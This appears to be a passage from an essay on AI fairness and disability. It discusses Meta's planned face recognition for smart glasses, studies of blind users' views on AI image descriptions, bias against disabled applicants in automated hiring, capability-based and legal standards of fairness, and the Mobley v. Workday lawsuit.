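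There is some evidence that this could work. Findlater and colleagues cite a study in which onlookers were more accepting of a head-worn camera if they thought the wearer was disabled. In another study, sighted workers were more willing to share personal information through such a device with visually impaired colleagues than with sighted ones. Findlater and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion than Bennett and Keyes, suggesting that laws restricting face recognition could include exceptions for "assistive use", like the rules that let service animals go where other animals can't.

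### Meta's Name Tag

Meta's plan to add face recognition to its camera-equipped Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses is a good test of the surveillance argument. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was developing the feature under the internal name Name Tag. According to a Meta memo from May 2025, the company considered offering it first at a conference for blind people and then to the general public. It didn't go ahead with the conference launch. *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) recounts that the memo also proposed a wider release in a "dynamic political environment", when likely critics would be busy with other things. Ariana Aboulafia, who leads work on disability and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls this use of accessibility a Trojan horse.

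On 13 April, 75 organisations asked Meta to abandon the feature, in a letter that the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published. They argued that no design change or opt-out would make it safe, because stalkers, abusers and immigration agents could identify strangers without their knowledge. They also mentioned that face recognition misidentifies Black and East Asian people more often than white people. But their main objection would get stronger if the software became more accurate, because a stalker could then identify women of every race more reliably. This is very strong support for the insufficiency claim, and it doesn't depend on any disputed view of medicine or disability.

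The prediction about shaming looks wrong in this case. The signatories show no sign of worrying that they might seem to be against blind people. Their letter never mentions blind people or accessibility, and no organisation on the list is recognisably one for blind people. The critics' failing was instead to leave out the group with the best reason to want some version of the feature.

In June, WIRED found that much of Name Tag was already in the glasses' companion app, which was on more than 50 million phones. According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026), one AI model would detect a face, another would crop it, and a third would turn it into a biometric signature to compare with a database on the phone. The app would also have stored faces it couldn't recognise. Horne noted in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further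 along than you realize* (2026) that parts of the system had been in the app since January, although Meta hadn't switched it on.

Before WIRED published its report on 4 June, a Meta spokesman said "the feature does not exist". The company removed nearly all the code the next day. The following Monday the same spokesman called the feature "purely exploratory" and said Meta had made no final decision. Meta didn't respond when WIRED asked whether it was building Name Tag for blind or low-vision people.

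Meta's plan to launch the feature at a conference for blind people may have been an assistive pretext. The conference could also have been a sensible place to try it out, since blind people would benefit from it more than anyone, but the remark about timing makes that innocent explanation harder to believe. Still, Meta dropped the conference launch and didn't take WIRED's invitation to defend the feature as an aid for blind people. The episode shows that a company considered something very like an assistive pretext, but not that the tactic works.

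Blind people's own views are harder to find in this dispute. Aboulafia quotes the American Foundation for the Blind as calling Meta's glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence", but that comment is about the glasses in general, not Name Tag. She also says that some blind people find the glasses useful and some already use other apps to recognise faces or read expressions. So there is some demand for face recognition, though not necessarily for Meta's version. Blind people would also be among those it exposed, and a blind passer-by can't see the small light that is the only sign the glasses are recording.

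Equal access is a useful test here. Findlater and colleagues ask whether a face recognition app should name only people the user knows well, or also distant acquaintances, online friends and strangers. Sighted people recognise their friends but don't know the names of strangers on a train, so equal access justifies telling a blind person that a friend has come in, but not naming the strangers. According to Aboulafia, Meta's feature might have covered only people connected to the user on its platforms, or anyone with a public account. The second version goes well beyond equal access. A careful fairness argument would have restrained Meta, which counts against the danger claim.

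Fairness can't settle whether Meta's other customers, who bought most of the seven million pairs sold in 2025, should have the feature too. An exception for assistive use would have to apply to the person, not the product. Meta would therefore need to know which customers were blind, and many disabled people have good reasons not to disclose their disability. A better solution might be an app that recognises only people who have agreed to it, such as the user's friends and colleagues. The 75 organisations want no face recognition on Meta's devices, so they would reject this too. Their position seems too strict if the people recognised have consented, though Meta's record gives the organisations good reason not to trust it with such an app.

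### Both ends of the camera

*It's Complicated*, an interview study that Bennett published two years after the essay, follows the essay's advice to other researchers. She and her colleagues interviewed 25 people who relied on image descriptions and belonged to groups that AI often describes wrongly. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or people of colour, 11 were transgender or non-binary, and three were in both groups.

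Most of the 25 participants wanted to know more about how people in photos look. One woman with wavy, frizzy hair didn't trust hair products unless the models had hair like hers. But when a describer can't ask the person in the photo about their race or gender, 24 participants wanted visible details, such as skin tone, instead of a guess. Seeing AI did guess at gender. It described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man.

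Bennett and colleagues asked whether AI should describe people's race, gender and disabilities. Six participants wanted companies to release such descriptions and improve them over time. One participant preferred something to nothing, even if some of it was wrong. Nine thought companies should deal with the bias before release, and ten doubted that release was appropriate at all. Some feared that blind people would absorb the software's biases with no way of checking them. These numbers don't show what blind people generally think, because Bennett recruited through activist groups and the interviewers raised the subject of bias if participants didn't.

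Bennett and colleagues strongly advise against AI descriptions of people for now, and suggest software that helps humans write better descriptions. This advice fits the views of the 19 participants who didn't want an immediate release, but it would deny the other six something they had asked for.

The study improves on the essay in two ways. First, it bases the worry about judgement on dependence, since a person with no other source of descriptions can't easily refuse a harmful one. This explains the trust in bad captions better than awe of technology does. Second, it proposes a rule, where the essay only asked questions. Under this rule, companies shouldn't release such a tool until the communities it affects most have helped to shape and evaluate it. The rule doesn't cover what a company should do when those communities disagree, as the study's 25 participants did. The study still treats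 fairness as too narrow, and warns that the appeal of accessibility may be used to excuse surveillance even when the software is fair. But it gives much more weight to what blind people gain from the technology, and several participants thought more descriptions might be worth having even if they did some harm.

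## Automated hiring and the call for more data on disabled people

Bennett and Keyes mention employment only in passing, but other researchers have applied their argument to hiring. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) reports that 19% of disabled American adults had jobs in 2018, compared with 66% of other adults. Part of that gap exists because disabled people are older on average, but discrimination contributes too. Employers now use software to rank résumés, score online tests and assess recorded interviews. When this software works badly for disabled people, the usual proposal is to collect more data on them.

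### A shortlist of 20

In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Trewin, the IBM researcher whose definition of fairness Bennett and Keyes use, gives the example of a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. Everyone takes an online test, and software uses the results, résumés and application letters to choose 20 people to interview. Since the software selects 2% of all applicants, group fairness requires it to select about 2% of the disabled ones, which is one person.

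Five of the 50 disabled applicants use screen readers or magnifiers. The test isn't fully accessible, so they answer slowly, and the software treats slow answers as a sign of weak skills and rejects all five. The shortlist still meets group fairness as long as it includes one of the other 45. It arguably also passes the essay's fairness test, because a non-disabled person who gave the same answers in the same time would get the same score.

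Checking the five separately wouldn't reveal much. If the employer picked 20 names at random, all five would be left out about 90% of the time, so their absence from one shortlist proves nothing. An auditor would need about 30 such shortlists before chance became an unlikely explanation. The auditor would also need to know which applicants used a screen reader or magnifier, and employers often don't have that information.

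Dropping response time from the score would remove this penalty immediately, without requiring anyone to disclose a disability. It wouldn't help an applicant whose screen reader can't read a question, or who runs out of time before the last page. It also wouldn't remove any bias the software had learned from recruiters who overlooked disabled applicants in the past. But it is an easy improvement, and a developer would find it by asking whether response time means the same thing for everyone, which is a question about fairness. So the example is strong evidence against relying on group fairness, but only weak evidence for the insufficiency claim, because a more careful kind of fairness would reveal the problem.

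### Why more data may not help

More representative data sometimes reduce bias. IBM's face analysis software had made far more mistakes on Black women than on white men. Trewin describes how IBM rebalanced the training data and cut the disparity by an order of magnitude, but doubts that the same approach would work as well for disability.

One reason is that machine learning finds patterns across many similar cases, but disabilities differ in kind and severity, often change over time, and can occur together. Developers of autism software can add more girls to their data, but someone with an unusual combination of impairments may remain an outlier even in a very large dataset.

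Disabled people also have good reason not to supply the data. Trewin cites a 2018 field experiment by Mason Ameri and colleagues, who sent job applications to employers. Applications whose cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. American law also forbids employers to ask applicants about disabilities, which protects applicants but leaves auditors with little data.

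Jutta Treviranus, of the Ontario College of Art and Design University, argued in an abstract for the ACM ASSETS workshop that filling gaps in the data won't be enough, because "majority data will always overwhelm minority data". In Trewin's example, software that misjudged all five users of screen readers and magnifiers, and nobody else, would be right about 99.5% of applicants. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, it could misjudge all 50 such users and be just as accurate. "Always" is too strong, since developers can give rare cases extra weight or build separate models for them. But they would first have to know which cases are rare, and that again depends on disclosure.

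These are practical limits, and Trewin, who wants to make AI fairer, acknowledges most of them. Overcoming them wouldn't answer the objection Bennett and Keyes made to autism software, that equal accuracy doesn't change who holds power. With perfect data on every disability, the employer would still decide what counts as a good worker, and applicants would have no say in how it judged them.

### The case for collecting it

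Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) make the best case for gathering data in another paper at the workshop, *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*. They propose that researchers identify where AI might fail disabled people, test whether it does, build public datasets for such tests, and invent methods where the existing ones fall short. They admit that many of their examples are guesses. For example, software that infers personality from writing might misjudge autistic job applicants, and online labour platforms that use speed to detect spammers might flag disabled workers. Without data nobody can tell which of these worries are justified, and a single overall accuracy figure hides failures that affect a small group.

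Guo and colleagues openly acknowledge the difficulties. They ask whether researchers may gather data about disabled people from the web, whether pooling it would expose those people to harm, and whether people with some intellectual disabilities can give informed consent. They also ask whether to build certain systems at all, which is the question Bennett and Keyes care about most, but Guo and colleagues' research plan doesn't depend on the answer.

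Their case is much stronger for testing software than for training it. A few dozen paid testers could discover that an online test doesn't work with screen readers, but a model would need data from far more people. Researchers can also test for some biases without any personal data, by comparing how a program rates sentences such as "I am a person with mental illness" and "I am a tall person". In another abstract for the workshop, Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google reported that software for moderating online conversations rated texts that mentioned disability as more "toxic", and that a second program rated them as more negative. Neither program was a hiring tool, and both are older than today's language models, but a résumé screener with the same bias would penalise applicants for disclosing a disability, much as the employers in the field experiment did.

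### Nineteen job seekers on AI interviews

In *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 disabled people in the United States about automated job interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions and AI assesses the recordings. Eleven spoke in focus groups and eight individually. Nine of the 19 had been through such an interview. The researchers showed participants a marketing video from HireVue, a company that sells interview software, then explained how AI measures faces and voices and turns the measurements into scores. They asked for reactions at each stage.

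The participants disliked the technology, and Kameswaran and colleagues group their complaints under four headings:

- **Normal behaviour.** The software seemed to reward traits such as steady eye contact and an expressive tone, which some disabled people find difficult or painful.
- **One-sided information.** Applicants couldn't learn about the employer. One woman with cerebral palsy used ordinary interviews to find out whether a building had a lift and how staff treated disability.
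- **Autonomy.** Applicants lost control over how they presented themselves. Several feared software that detects disability automatically, because it would take away their choice about disclosure.
- **Privacy.** Participants didn't know where their recordings would go or whether companies would use them to train AI.

A few participants liked being able to record their answers at home at a convenient time.

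None of the nine participants with experience of AI interviews had succeeded in them, but the study had no comparison group, and hiring is competitive. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and advocacy groups. They also told participants that HireVue's software analyses facial expressions, but Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, report that HireVue had stopped doing so after an outside audit. Some of the strongest reactions may therefore have been to a feature the company had dropped years earlier. The audit seems to have done some good, which counts a little against the danger claim.

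The complaint about one-sided information is the study's best evidence for the insufficiency claim. Even if the software scored everyone with equal accuracy, the woman with cerebral palsy still couldn't ask it about the lift. Another participant had filed complaints when she thought her disability had affected a hiring decision. An applicant who receives only an unexplained rejection from a machine has much less on which to base a complaint. But the participants tended to compare AI with considerate interviewers, and many interviewers aren't, as with one man who described being asked what was going on with his back.

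Kameswaran and colleagues also criticize the call for more diverse datasets, arguing that it sidesteps questions of power and could lead to closer surveillance of marginalised people. This is the best argument that pursuing fairness in hiring could be dangerous, because it could give sensitive information to employers whom disabled applicants have reason to fear. But they describe this surveillance as a risk, not as something they observed. Independent testers could reduce the risk by holding the data themselves.

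A disability justice approach to recruitment starts from experiences like these and examines the norms behind a biased score, such as the assumption that a good salesperson looks people in the eye, before trying to correct the score. On this view, fairness methods have a place because they can reduce some disparities, but they flatten the differences among disabled people and can't make hiring accessible on their own. This repeats the insufficiency claim but not the danger claim. The approach still doesn't give employers a way to decide when a hiring system is good enough to use.

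### A standard for justice

Lundgard, who also spoke at the workshop, tries to supply such a standard. He draws on philosophers who measure justice by people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be things they value. One of these philosophers is Elizabeth Anderson. Bennett and Keyes adapted their title from one of hers but left aside her work on capabilities, which Lundgard uses.

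Like Hoffmann, capability theorists think that distributing resources isn't enough if some people can't use them. A recruitment website, for example, could look generous by sending disabled people more than their share of invitations to take application tests, but an invitation is worthless to a blind applicant whose screen reader can't read the test. Anyone can check a count of invitations, whereas capabilities are harder to compare because each person's depend on their circumstances.

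Lundgard outlines a process for measuring capabilities. Developers and the people a system affects first agree on which capabilities matter. For hiring, these might include completing the test and reaching a human recruiter. They then choose an indicator for each capability, such as whether applicants finish the test without reporting difficulties. They can convert the indicators to scores between 0 and 1 and combine them, for example by averaging, or keep some of the evidence in words. Finally, the developers redesign the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, and then raise the minimum.

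Averaging the scores is a mistake, because a blind applicant who can phone a recruiter (1) but can't complete the test (0) would average 0.5, the same as someone who can half do both. The minimum should apply to each capability separately, at least for those an applicant can't do without. With that change, Lundgard's proposal is a clear advance on the essay, because it specifies what a developer should measure and when the system isn't good enough. It also allows participants to conclude that nobody should build the system.

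The proposal depends heavily on the quality of the consultation. People may disagree about what matters, or expect too little because they have never had more, and a company may consult them only for show. Lundgard replies that his framework can incorporate theories of power. But Bennett and Keyes mainly worry that companies have the power to ignore the people they consult, so this reply doesn't help much unless someone can compel companies to listen.

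### When the law requires unequal treatment

The law can compel companies, though critics of fairness, such as Hoffmann, often distrust antidiscrimination law. Binns and Kirkham, who cite the essay, show that British disability law does not equate fairness with identical treatment, contrary to one of the critics' complaints. An employer generally breaks the law if it favours either sex over the other, but it may treat disabled people more favourably than others, and sometimes it must. If its practices put a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, it has to make reasonable adjustments. Britain's highest court explained in 2004 that disability law "does not expect each to be treated in the same way".

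Binns and Kirkham imagine an employer whose AI scores video interviews and marks down people with speech impairments. The employer could comply with the law by giving the score less weight for those applicants. It would then be treating applicants differently because some are disabled, which the definition of fairness in "What Is the Point of Fairness?" rules out. So the law already contains a better idea of fairness than the one Bennett and Keyes attack.

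But it answers only part of their criticism. An employer has to make adjustments only if it knows, or ought to know, about the disability, so applicants usually have to disclose it and accept the risk. (Shops and public services, by contrast, must plan for disabled people they haven't met.) The employer also chooses which adjustment to make. An adjustment makes an exception for the applicant but gives them no say in the design of the system, which was built around other people.

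Applicants can also sue for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. They don't have to show that the employer knew about their disability or explain why the rule has this effect, which helps when the rule is hidden in software. But employers can defend a rule that is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Binns and Kirkham think the main weakness of disability law is enforcement, because the law relies on disabled people to bring cases themselves.

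Under data protection law, employers can often collect disability data to test their software, but using an applicant's disability in a fully automated decision is much harder to justify. It requires either explicit consent, which applicants can't freely give to a company they hope will hire them, or one of a few narrow public-interest grounds. An employer could therefore break equality law by ignoring a speech impairment and data protection law by taking it into account. Binns and Kirkham conclude that some systems might be impossible to use lawfully, and that this may be a good thing. Ordinary legal rules would then keep a harmful system out of use, which is what Bennett and Keyes hoped to achieve by appealing to justice. But an employer could probably avoid these limits by having a person make the final decision.

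### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent American test case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a flaw in it could shut the same person out of many jobs.

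The case has made the most progress on age discrimination. On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes the company's court filings, that decision covers only the claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, so it does not help people who were rejected because of a disability.

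The case against Workday still includes disability claims. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Sunil (2026) lists disability discrimination among the allegations in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. The plaintiffs now want the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective. It describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and points out that each customer sets up the software differently. The hearing on the age collective is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

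Mobley says he faced discrimination as a Black, older and disabled man, but the collective claim addresses only his age, an example of the single-axis thinking Hoffmann criticizes. Disabled applicants may also find it harder than older ones to sue as a group because disabilities vary so much. The same software could disadvantage a blind applicant and one with depression for completely different reasons. This variety also makes disability hard to learn from data.

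Even so, antidiscrimination law is probably the most useful tool disabled applicants have. Disability justice and the capability approach better describe what hiring should be like, but neither can force a company to answer a complaint. A lawsuit can, and this one has made a large vendor defend its software in court. That is hard to reconcile with the danger claim, since a demand for fairness has given applicants some power over a company that otherwise has nearly all of it. Legislators could give applicants more. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Kameswaran and colleagues point out that New York's rules on automated hiring tools cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability.
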